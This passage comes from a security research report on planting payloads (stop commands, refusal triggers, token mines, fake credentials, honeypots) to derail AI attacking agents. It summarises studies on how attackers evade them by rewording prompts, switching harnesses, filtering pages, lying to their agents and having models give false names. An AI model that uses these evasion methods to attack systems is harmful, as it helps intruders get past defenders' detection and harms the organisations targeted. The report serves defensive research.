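Even if hardening made every embedded command useless, defenders as a group would probably still be better off. The companies that plant decoys also use AI agents to read email, logs and code, and anyone who can get text in front of those agents can attempt an injection. An intruder who hijacks an agent with access to company accounts can use it to act inside the company's systems.

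Hardening also makes legitimate agents less likely to be derailed by the defender's payloads. Lee and Park put AutoGuard's text on the websites of WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate on those tasks fell from 13.1% to 4.4%. Hardening that helped legitimate agents ignore the text would prevent part of that drop, but it would help attackers' agents in the same way.

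The defender can also still detect an agent that resists the payload. In Tracebit's July tests, no agent completed an attack path without setting off a canary, even when the context bomb failed to stop it.

This account is complicated by attackers' ability to choose their model. Some of the local models that Schneier expects them to use may have little hardening. Suppose an embedded command to quit stops 60% of unhardened agents and 2% of hardened ones. If 70% of intruders use unhardened models, the command stops about 43% of all intruders. If only 20% do, it stops about 14%. The value of embedded commands therefore depends on how many attackers use weakly hardened models, and nobody has a reliable count of them.

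Attackers have no reason to prefer an unhardened model for its own sake. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that all but one of the main hardening methods can only be applied by whoever trains the model. Attackers therefore depend on the developer for most of these methods, but they get the benefit without extra work as soon as the developer releases hardened open weights.

That may already be happening. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks used files an attacker had left exposed to trace one attack campaign to DeepSeek and an open harness called Hermes Agent. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek and GLM models running in Hermes Agent recognised the published injection, as Claude did. An attacker who avoids the best-known hosted models may therefore still have an agent that resists injected commands.

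The worst case for a defender is an open-weight model that runs on the attacker's own machine, is still hardened, and no longer refuses requests. Of the four kinds of payload, only false information would still have much chance of working, or a token mine if the defender had guessed which model the attacker was using.

### Stop signals that a hardened model could accept

Developers might be able to keep the benefits of hardening and still let a system's owner stop an intruder's agent. OpenAI's chain of command lets a higher level give authority to tool output, so a developer could give it only to notices from the owner that the agent isn't authorised to be there. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme on attacking agents.

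The owner would need to sign the notice digitally with a secret key linked to the system's internet address, so that anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the owner wrote it. The notice would also name the system and include an expiry date, to make it harder to reuse elsewhere. The owner's agents and hired testers could carry signed permits that override it.

A model can't reliably check a signature just by reading it, so a separate program has to check it. If that program is part of the harness, the attacker can leave it out. If the provider runs it, the provider can scan what the harness sends to the model and stop the run when it finds a valid notice. The model could then still ignore every command in its data. This scheme would work only where a provider filters the model's input, so it couldn't stop a model on an attacker's own machine. It would mainly be a cleaner replacement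 for refusal triggers, because the owner wouldn't have to store text about weapons and the provider would know exactly why the run had stopped.

The signature proves who wrote the notice but not that the agent is doing anything wrong. An intruder who took over a system might get its key and use it to shut out the owner's repair agents. Criminals could put valid notices on their own servers to keep investigators' agents away, and malware authors already plant text to stop AI analysis. Ordinary companies might use notices against price-comparison tools or journalists. Someone could copy a bank's genuine notice into an email to halt the assistant that reads it. The provider sees only the text the harness passes on, so it would have to work out from the agent's commands whether the agent was really connected to the bank.

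The alternative is to train models to treat an unsigned notice as evidence about whether their task is legitimate, so that they might stop or ask the user for proof of permission. This would need different training from today's, with data that includes tasks where stopping is the right outcome. RAISED teaches a model to follow guidance that it needs to finish the user's task, whereas obeying such a notice means leaving the task unfinished.

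Anyone can forge an unsigned notice. This would usually do less damage than a forged command, since stopping an assistant doesn't leak files, but a rival could still easily halt a company's agents. AutoGuard's results also suggest that it's hard to write a notice that stops only malicious agents. When Lee and Park had a model reword their text to spare legitimate agents, performance on WebArena recovered, but malicious agents' refusal rate fell by more than 10% on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

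Attackers can also lie to their own agents, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude. If the operator claims the work is authorised but a file on the target's server states that it isn't, a model hardened against injection has been trained to believe the operator.

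## What attackers can change without retraining a model

An attacker writes the agent's instructions, chooses its harness and model, and can change any of these between attempts without waiting for a developer to train a more resistant model. A payload that worked last week can therefore fail today on the same model.

### Instructions that explain what a decoy looks like

*Rouxii* (September 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark built an attacking agent, also called Rouxii, and ran two versions that used the same models, tools and practice network and differed only in their prompts. One version received the plain output of its tools. The other received the same output, but its prompt also pointed out known signs of a honeypot (a fake service that records whoever attacks it) and gave a rule for judging them.

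The network had eleven arrangements of real, fake and missing services. The fakes were three well-known open-source honeypots, one imitating a remote login service and two imitating industrial equipment such as fuel-tank gauges. The researchers used three open-weight models of roughly 30 billion parameters and repeated the whole test twelve times. Of the 1,544 resulting reports, 792 came from the two versions of Rouxii. The rest came from two older attacking agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT, included for comparison.

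| Attacking agent | Decoys correctly identified | Real login service mistaken for a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii, informed prompt | 979 of 1,008 (97%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| Rouxii, plain prompt | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 7 of 142 (4.9%) |
| PentestGPT | 106 of 1,008 (11%) | 19 of 101 (18.8%) |
| HackingBuddyGPT (login service only) | 31 of 198 (16%) | 35 of 182 (19.2%) |

The informed agents did better even though their tools found telltale signs about as often. On the industrial decoys, these signs appeared in 853 of 857 cases with the plain prompt and in all 861 with the informed one, but the agents identified only 11% of the decoys with the plain prompt, compared with 97% with the informed one. With the plain prompt, Gemma 4 recognised the fake login service all 48 times but none of the 288 industrial fakes. With the informed prompt, it recognised every decoy.

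The researchers conclude that framing, rather than evidence, limits detection. But the informed agents were also told what the evidence meant, so "framing" understates the change. The paper's other description, a knowledge gap, fits better because the models' training data probably included a lot about login servers and little about fuel gauges. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill such a gap with a prompt, but not that a general instruction to watch for traps would do the same.

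It also tested only honeypots whose weaknesses other researchers had already published. Knowing those weaknesses would help little against a newly written payload, or against a fake password in a genuine cloud account, where there is no honeypot software to recognise. The false-alarm rate comes from a single real login service. The researchers had no real industrial equipment, so we don't know how often the informed agents would have dismissed a genuine fuel gauge as fake.

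A prompt can also make embedded commands less effective. AutoGuard's stop text, for example, worked far less often on agents whose operator had told them to ignore such text.

Some of an agent's behaviour is harder to change without retraining. In *Say Shibboleth*, researchers told six models to give a false name. The names then no longer helped the defender identify the models, but the way the models wrote still did.

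### A different harness or model

Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the prompt. With the same three models, Rouxii reached a verdict on every decoy, while PentestGPT did not in 626 of 1,008 cases. In 115 of those, it reported findings about a service it had never contacted. Rouxii has tools built to communicate with industrial equipment, while PentestGPT lets the model choose its own, and the models mostly chose general-purpose tools that can't do this properly.

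PentestGPT running on DeepSeek averaged 148 minutes per run, while Rouxii with the plain prompt averaged about five minutes across the three models. Some of this difference arises because PentestGPT is designed for ordinary office networks. Even so, a decoy that occupies one harness for two hours may barely delay another.

The harness also processes tool output before the model reads it. *Say Shibboleth* used this to tell harnesses apart, for instance by checking whether secrets in the output were masked. Its probes identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. If a defender stores a payload as the value of a fake secret, as Tracebit did with its context bombs, masking could prevent the model from seeing it. A harness that masks only strings resembling keys probably wouldn't mask a payload written as a sentence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

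Tracebit's July results can't establish how much the harness matters, because no model ran in more than one. The company ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, as its agreement with Anthropic required, and the other four models in an open-source harness called OpenCode.

An attacker can also use separate programs, instead of the model, to judge whether a machine is a decoy. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used such programs to estimate how likely a machine was to be genuine, both before and after breaking into it. The agent had a fixed budget for running the model. It favoured machines that looked genuine and had serious flaws, and gave lower priority to those that had already used a lot of the budget. It skipped or abandoned machines that looked too suspicious, so it might never read a payload stored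 on one.

Xie and colleagues tested the policy on 8 honeypots and 12 genuine machines, and report that it let agents use their budget effectively. However, they had configured the genuine machines to allow a type of outgoing connection that the honeypots blocked. On a company network with strict controls on outgoing traffic, real machines might look like honeypots, and the agent might skip them.

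Changing the model is simpler still. An attacker whose model hits a refusal trigger can switch to an uncensored one. Tracebit's October traps stopped four models completely, but GPT-6 Astra usually got past them, so an attacker whose cheaper model failed could pay for Astra instead.

### Filtering the text first

Most studies of payloads assume that the attacker doesn't know about them. Lee and Park made that assumption in their main tests of AutoGuard, then dropped it for one experiment in the February 2026 version of their paper. In that experiment, a second model removed anything that looked like a suspicious system message from each web page before the attacking agent read it.

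The filter undid nearly all of the payload's effect. The attacker success rate returned to 79% for collecting personal details and 84% for writing divisive comments. On pages with no payload, the five mainstream models in the main tests succeeded 67% to 83% of the time at the first task and 74% to 100% at the second.

Filtering made each page take about 3.1 times as long to process and cost 32% more. Attackers have to filter every page because they can't know in advance which ones contain a payload.

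Lee and Park call this a substantial economic barrier, which seems too strong. An attacker can process pages in parallel to make up the lost time, and an extra 32% is small compared with what Tracebit's traps added to the cost of a run.

A filter could probably remove AutoGuard's text easily, because an official notice addressed to the agent stands out from the rest of the page. A fake password looks like a real one, so a filter that removed it would tend to remove real passwords the attacker wants. Lee and Park didn't test the filter on false information, so this is only an inference.

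The filter is itself a language model, so a refusal trigger might stop it. The harness could then discard that page and continue, so the loss would be one page instead of the whole run. Lee and Park didn't test that either.

#### Making the filter delete the wrong thing

Lee and Park responded by disguising the information the attacker wanted as malicious text, so the attacker's own filter deleted it. A script on the page restored the normal text for human visitors. The attacker's success rate for collecting personal details fell from 79% to 8%.

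For divisive comments, the rate rose from 84% to 97%. The filter removed the entire news article, but the agent still wrote hostile comments about the politician, using information the model had learned in training. Lee and Park argue that the reply still neutralised the attack's sophistication, because the comments were generic and had nothing to do with the article. Generic comments may be less convincing to readers, but they still serve an attacker who only wants a large volume of abuse.

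The reply therefore protects information that an attacker has to copy, but not a site that an attacker only wants to post on. It also works only if the agent reads the page's underlying code. Lee and Park acknowledge that an attacker can use additional resources to reconstruct what the script displays. An agent that works from screenshots of an ordinary browser would presumably see the restored text anyway.

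The method would be harder to use inside a company network. Programs there have to read their own configuration files and credentials, and no browser script restores disguised text before they read it, so the defender would have to change every program that uses a disguised file.

### What suspicion costs the attacker

An attacker who teaches an agent to expect deception may also make it less effective. In *Webinar*, Brucato (2026) summarises Tracebit's first study of AI attackers, which covered ten models and 951 runs in a cloud account. Merely warning a model that deception might be present could "dramatically cut full compromise", and hrbrmstrMD highlights a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7.

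People react similarly. *Rouxii* cites the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional red teamers attacked networks with or without decoys, and with or without a warning. Those warned made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were decoys.

This need not contradict Rouxii's 97%, because the two prompts gave agents different information. Tracebit's warning made agents suspicious without specifying what to look for, whereas Rouxii's informed prompt explained how to recognise particular fakes, so agents could be cautious about those and carry on with everything else.

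Suppose a network has 90 real services and 10 decoys, and an agent avoids any service it classifies as fake. At the rates for Rouxii's plain prompt, it would avoid about two decoys and four real services. At the informed rates, it would avoid nearly all ten decoys and probably no more than one real service. At PentestGPT's rates, it would avoid one decoy and 17 real services. The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate for one login service applies to every real service, which is unlikely, but it shows how an attacker loses real targets when the agent mistakes them for decoys.

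Even the informed agents became more cautious when reminded. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next step, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. The model dropped 23% of its planned attacks with the plain prompt (183 of 795) and 40% with the informed prompt (234 of 584). These plans covered both real services and decoys, and the paper doesn't report them separately, so some of the dropped attacks may have been on real targets.

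Other evidence suggests that suspicion makes little difference. In *Hacking the Hackers*, models that mentioned a possible trap in their reasoning avoided it only 20% of the time. This may conflict with Tracebit's results because Tracebit's agents were working in a live account, whereas these models answered a questionnaire in which falling for a trap had no consequences. The questionnaire models also became suspicious on their own, while the operator prompted the suspicion in Tracebit's agents, and models give an operator's words more weight. hrbrmstrMD notes that the Honeyquest researchers, whose work the white paper summarises, want a follow-up study of which difference matters.

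Tracebit points out that defenders can't use the warning directly because they don't write the attacker's prompt. They can plant a warning where the agent will read it, and the fake security report in Tracebit's October test was very effective on four models. But an attacker can tell the agent to disregard such reports, and GPT-6 Astra still performed well without that instruction.

### How publication shortens a payload's life

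Attackers can only prepare for payloads they know about. Tracebit plans to keep adding to its public collection of context bombs, but an attacker can program a harness to delete any string in the collection. This needs no second model and costs almost nothing. Exact matching would miss a reworded string, though, so the attacker might still need a filter like the one in the AutoGuard test.

Published payloads can also end up in models' training data, and Tracebit expects this to happen with its own research. Training a new model takes longer than editing a harness, but it affects every attacker who uses that model.

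Keeping a payload secret works only for a while, because each use reveals it. When a payload stops an agent, the payload's text usually remains in the harness's log, where the operator can find it. Suppose 200 companies plant the same string and each has a 1% chance per month of exposing it to an attacker who shares it. The chance that the string stays secret for a month is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each company used its own wording, each version would have a 99% chance of staying secret that month.

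Finding separate wordings takes a lot of work, though. Tracebit discarded most of its candidate strings because they failed in realistic attacks, so a company that rewrites a working payload can't assume the new version will work. False information is easier to vary, because two companies can plant completely different fake passwords without having to find wording that sets off a particular model.

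Defenders also tend to leave old decoys in place. *Rouxii* describes a cycle in which researchers publish a way to recognise a honeypot and its maintainers then fix the flaw, but only for people who install the update. An earlier internet survey found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated for at least 31 months and could still have been recognised by anyone who had read the published research. Tracebit warns that AI agents can quickly pick out decoys that don't match their surroundings or look long unused. It also warns that models now change so often that a successful test from three months ago is no longer reassuring.

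Publishing a way to make new payloads should do less harm than publishing a fixed set. *Say Shibboleth* releases its traps and the software that designs and tests new ones. An attacker can study both, but a defender can use the software to produce a trap that no attacker has seen.

Announcing that decoys are in use, without revealing what they look like, may even help defenders. It gives attackers the kind of vague warning that hindered the red teamers in Tularosa and the agents in Tracebit's first study. Passing the warning on to an agent may make it more hesitant, but an operator who withholds it leaves the agent unprepared for decoys.

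## Combining payloads when the attacker's model is unknown

Attackers can switch models and harnesses between attempts, so a defender who plants only one payload has to guess what the attacker will run. Planting several makes the defense less dependent on that guess. Tracebit tried nine traps at once in its October test, but most studies measure payloads one at a time, so defenders have to work out the combined effect themselves.

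### Coverage

Coverage is the share of attacking agents that at least one payload derails. Let *s*ₘ be the share of attackers who use model *m*, and *p*ₘᵢ the success rate of payload *i* on that model. If the payloads fail independently of one another,

coverage = Σₘ *s*ₘ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − *p*ₘᵢ)]

The product Π is the chance that every payload fails on model *m*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works, and the sum weights this chance by the share of attackers who use each model.

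In this example with invented figures, half of all attackers use model A, 30% use model B, and 20% use model C, an uncensored model that they run themselves. The defender has a token mine made for A, a refusal trigger that suits B, and a false security report.

| Payload | Success on A | Success on B | Success on C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mine | 90% | 10% | 0% | 48% |
| Refusal trigger | 10% | 80% | 0% | 29% |
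| False report | 40% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 60% | 87% |

On model A, the chance that all three payloads fail is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 5.4%. The false report is the best single payload, with 50% coverage, although another payload beats it on both A and B. A defender with room for only two payloads should combine the false report with the token mine, which gives 78% coverage, rather than with the refusal trigger, which gives 63%.

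A mixed set also protects the defender against wrong guesses about what share of attackers use each model. If half the attackers turned out to use model C, with 30% on A and 20% on B, the token mine's coverage would drop from 48% to 29%, while all three payloads together would still cover 77%.

### Payloads that fail together

The 87% figure assumes that the payloads fail independently. If the weaker payloads stopped only agents that the strongest one would have stopped anyway, coverage would be 81%. The loss is small because, on each model, a single payload stops most of the agents that the combination stops. The loss can be much larger when the payloads are similar. Three versions of an order to quit, each of which stops 60% of agents on every model, would together stop 94% if they failed independently, but only 60% if they always failed on the same agents.

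Results from the February version of the AutoGuard study suggest that such overlap is common. Lee and Park separately tested a plain order to stop, a legal notice and AutoGuard's text on GPT-5.1 agents whose task was to write divisive comments about a politician. The refusal rates were 27%, 26% and 45%, which would combine to 70% if the texts failed independently. But all three texts failed when the operator disguised the request as logical reasoning, program execution or translation, with none producing more than 2 refusals in 30 runs. Multiplying the failure rates separately for each of the study's ten disguises lowers the combined estimate to 61%, and overlap within each disguise could lower it further. GPT-5.1 also refused 20% of the requests with no payload present, so not all of the 61% would be due to the texts.

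Payloads can also fail together because the agent never reads them. Suppose the success rates in the table apply only to agents that open the file containing the payload. If all three payloads are in one secret store that 70% of agents open, coverage falls from 87% to 61%. If each payload is in a different place that 70% of agents visit, and the visits are independent, coverage is 69%.

The formula leaves out interference between payloads. A command that the agent recognises as an injection can expose the decoys around it. This happened in *Say Shibboleth*, where the agents kept attacking but reported the injection to their operator, and one recommended flagging the server as a trap in case other agents came across it. A defender who plants both commands and decoys should probably keep them well apart.

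### Repeated attempts

Even high coverage may not hold off an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose 5% of attacking runs still succeed with the payloads in place. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 runs, that is about 64%. To keep the attacker's chance over 20 runs below 10%, the defender would have to cut the success rate per run to about 0.5%.

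Runs on the same model may not be independent, and an average rate can hide large differences between models. For example, the 5% rate of full control in Tracebit's July test is an average over five models, including zero for Opus and Gemini and 6% for GLM. Unless the number of runs differed greatly between models, at least one of DeepSeek and Kimi must have had a rate of around 10% or higher. An attacker using a model with a 10% success rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent runs, whereas one using Opus might fail all 20 times. Trying several models is an easy way for an attacker to find one that succeeds.

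The defender's best option is to use canary alerts to limit the number of attempts. If each run has a 5% chance of success and the defender cuts the attacker off after three, the attacker's overall chance of success is 14%, compared with 64% over twenty runs. This only works if the attacker can't easily return with other stolen credentials.

### Identifying the attacker's model

A defender who knew the attacker's model could choose the payload that works best on it. In the invented example, always identifying the model correctly and planting the one matching payload would cover 81% of attackers, compared with 50% for the best fixed payload. Planting all three payloads would cover even more, so identification is most useful when payloads interfere with one another or when the defender wants to expose legitimate agents to as few of them as possible.

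The identification also has to be accurate. If the defender named the right model 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other two at random, coverage would be 75%. At 50% accuracy it would be 52%, barely better than planting the false report without trying to identify the model.

*Say Shibboleth* has some of the strongest results on identifying the model behind an attacking agent. Its fake services require the model's name and several short pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment, before they release any credentials. The defender's software accepts the first plausible name. If there isn't one, it compares the writing with samples from known models, using the frequencies of short sequences of characters. On two services and 15 models, this identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, even when the harness or the type of task was new to the software.

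Most of that accuracy comes from agents naming themselves. The writing alone identified the model in only 36% to 54% of runs. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often the name of a retired model such as GPT-4o. The services therefore reject common false names and ask again.

An operator can exploit this reliance on names. The six models told to give a false name did so in 92% of runs, which cut the combined method's accuracy to 8%. Identification from the writing was still correct in 77% of these runs, though they covered fewer models than the main test and only one task. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a name only if they had writing samples from that model, which brought the combined accuracy back up to 79%. However, all the false names belonged to models without samples, so an attacker who gave the name of a model with samples would pass this check.

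A defender may not need to know the exact version of the attacker's model, because a payload that works on one model often works on closely related ones. *Say Shibboleth* describes another method, Trace, that identified the model's family from its shell commands in 98% of sessions. The test covered only one scenario and seven models, each from a different family.

A defender can also identify an agent's model by watching how it browses, but the results depend heavily on the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of agents running on 14 models as they looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. With a single harness, F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, ranged from 45% to 96% for individual models. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another,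 though training on both brought the average score to between 74% and 81%. The method was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data, so a defender might confidently choose a payload for the wrong model.

Asking the agent questions works better. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the test that websites use to keep out bots with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek V4 Flash always chose red and GPT-5.6 Luna always chose blue. If models choose the same option, removing it may tell them apart. For example, four models all chose the same board-game piece, but nearly always chose four different ones once it was removed. The website compares an agent's answers with each model's known preferences and picks the most likely match.

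Yan and colleagues used ten questions to identify 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%. In a test of four widely used agents, each running on seven models, accuracy was 99.7% with 30 answers. They had in mind a malicious website that tries to exploit visitors' agents during ordinary errands, such as checking the weather. A defender could put the same questions in front of a decoy login page, which would give an attacking agent a reason to answer them. But an operator who knew about the method could have a separate program choose the answers at random.

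A defender may be able to identify the attacker's model in time to choose a payload during the attack. In one run in *Say Shibboleth*, Kimi K3 named itself within nine seconds and completed five pieces of writing in about a minute. But the researchers designed their services to collect evidence for later analysis and didn't test choosing a payload during an attack.

The same services could help defenders who never identify an attacker's model in real time. The researchers plan to run them across the internet to track which models attackers use, which would provide the shares for the coverage formula. A small early deployment recorded an attack by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1, which wasn't among the 15 models in the study.

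### Harm to legitimate agents

Each added payload increases the chance of stopping a legitimate agent. Lee and Park's AutoGuard text against divisive comments cut GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 13.1% to 4.4%. Their separate texts against collecting personal details and scanning for vulnerabilities each cut it to 5.0%.

With the milder versions of the texts, GPT-4o's success rate was between 13.8% and 16%, slightly above the original 13.1%. The 13.1% is the benchmark's official figure, so some of the difference may come from the test setup.

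Lee and Park report that the milder wording reduced the defence's refusals by more than 10% on three of the five models, but the effect varied greatly. For agents scanning a site for vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate dropped from 97% to 46%, while GPT-4o's rose from 90% to 94%. The average rate across all five models and three activities fell from 80.9% to 71.9%. A defender would need to test a milder text on each model, because the average is a poor guide to how any one of them will respond.

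Even a payload that rarely stops legitimate agents can stop more of them than intruders, because legitimate agents usually far outnumber intruders. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a month, one run in 1,000 opens the file with the payload, and the payload stops 80% of those. The company would lose eight legitimate runs a month to guard against an intrusion that might happen once a year. Moving the payload somewhere the company's agents rarely look could help more than rewording it. Lee and Park suggest putting their text only on sensitive pages, such as member directories and administration panels.

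#### Payloads for models the defender doesn't use

Tracebit suggests choosing payloads that target models the defender doesn't use. A defender who uses only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and trusts those companies to block malicious use, could plant only the triggers that work on Chinese models. The defender's own agents could then read them without stopping.

This works only if the payloads transfer poorly. In the invented example, a defender who uses model A would remove the token mine. The refusal trigger and the false report would still cover 63% of attackers, but they would also derail 46% of the defender's own agents that read both. Removing the false report as well would cut that to 10%, but coverage would fall to 29%. An embedded command that works on nearly every model is ideal against an unknown attacker, but it is also the hardest to keep from harming the defender's agents.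 Token mines and optimised strings are easier to use selectively because they usually work on only a few related models.

The plan also doesn't cover attackers who use the same model as the defender. Companies often say publicly which AI products they use, so an attacker could choose a model to match. Relying on the model's provider to stop such an attacker is risky, given that a state-sponsored group got Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign.

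A defender could avoid much of this trade-off by filtering its own agents' input. Unlike an attacker, the defender knows the exact text of every payload and can delete it before the model reads it. But the filter would need a list of the payloads, and an intruder who found that list could filter them out too. The filter also wouldn't protect agents that belong to customers or contractors.

### What decoys add once the weakness is gone

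Fixing the weakness an attacker would use may protect a defender more than any combination of payloads. *Optional Traps* (November 2026) is unusual in measuring the two effects separately. Its author built a mock service that held synthetic records and had a debugging page that leaked a real key, which anyone could use to export them. Agents running on a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 tried to steal the records in 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

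| Condition | Sessions with a theft | Sessions in which the service cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left in place | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed and a fake key put in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every theft, so the fake key prevented no additional ones. The fake key did reveal the attacker, because any client that used it lost access for 15 minutes. In the one remaining session, the agent read the fake key but tried a different, invalid key.

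The experiment couldn't have shown that the decoy prevented more thefts, because removing the leak had already reduced them to zero. Defenders usually plant decoys because they expect to have missed some weaknesses, but this experiment left none. With only 20 sessions, the true theft rate in either protected condition could also be as high as about 16%, so the two conditions could still differ.

Decoys can fail when a real weakness remains. In an exploratory run with a 9.7-billion-parameter model, the decoys were in other parts of the service, and the agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did this in both decoy setups, each tested in one session. In the main experiment, the fake key was where the leak had been, and the agent's instructions named that page, which a real intruder would have to find.

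Fast detection matters most against an attacker who makes repeated attempts. In a cloud test, a login to a honeypot triggered an alert, and the service refused the attacker's otherwise valid key within about 0.3 seconds of the login starting. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But cutting off one agent doesn't stop the others. When five agents attacked together, three used a fake key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, while the other two kept their access.

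In another of these group tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there and lost its access. In the five-attacker test, which used the larger of the two models, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but didn't use it. These were single trials on one mock service with two small models, so they can't show how often a larger commercial model would make the same mistake. They still undermine the usual assumption that only an intruder touches a decoy. The study recommends narrow, easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block, because the blocked agent may be the defender's own.
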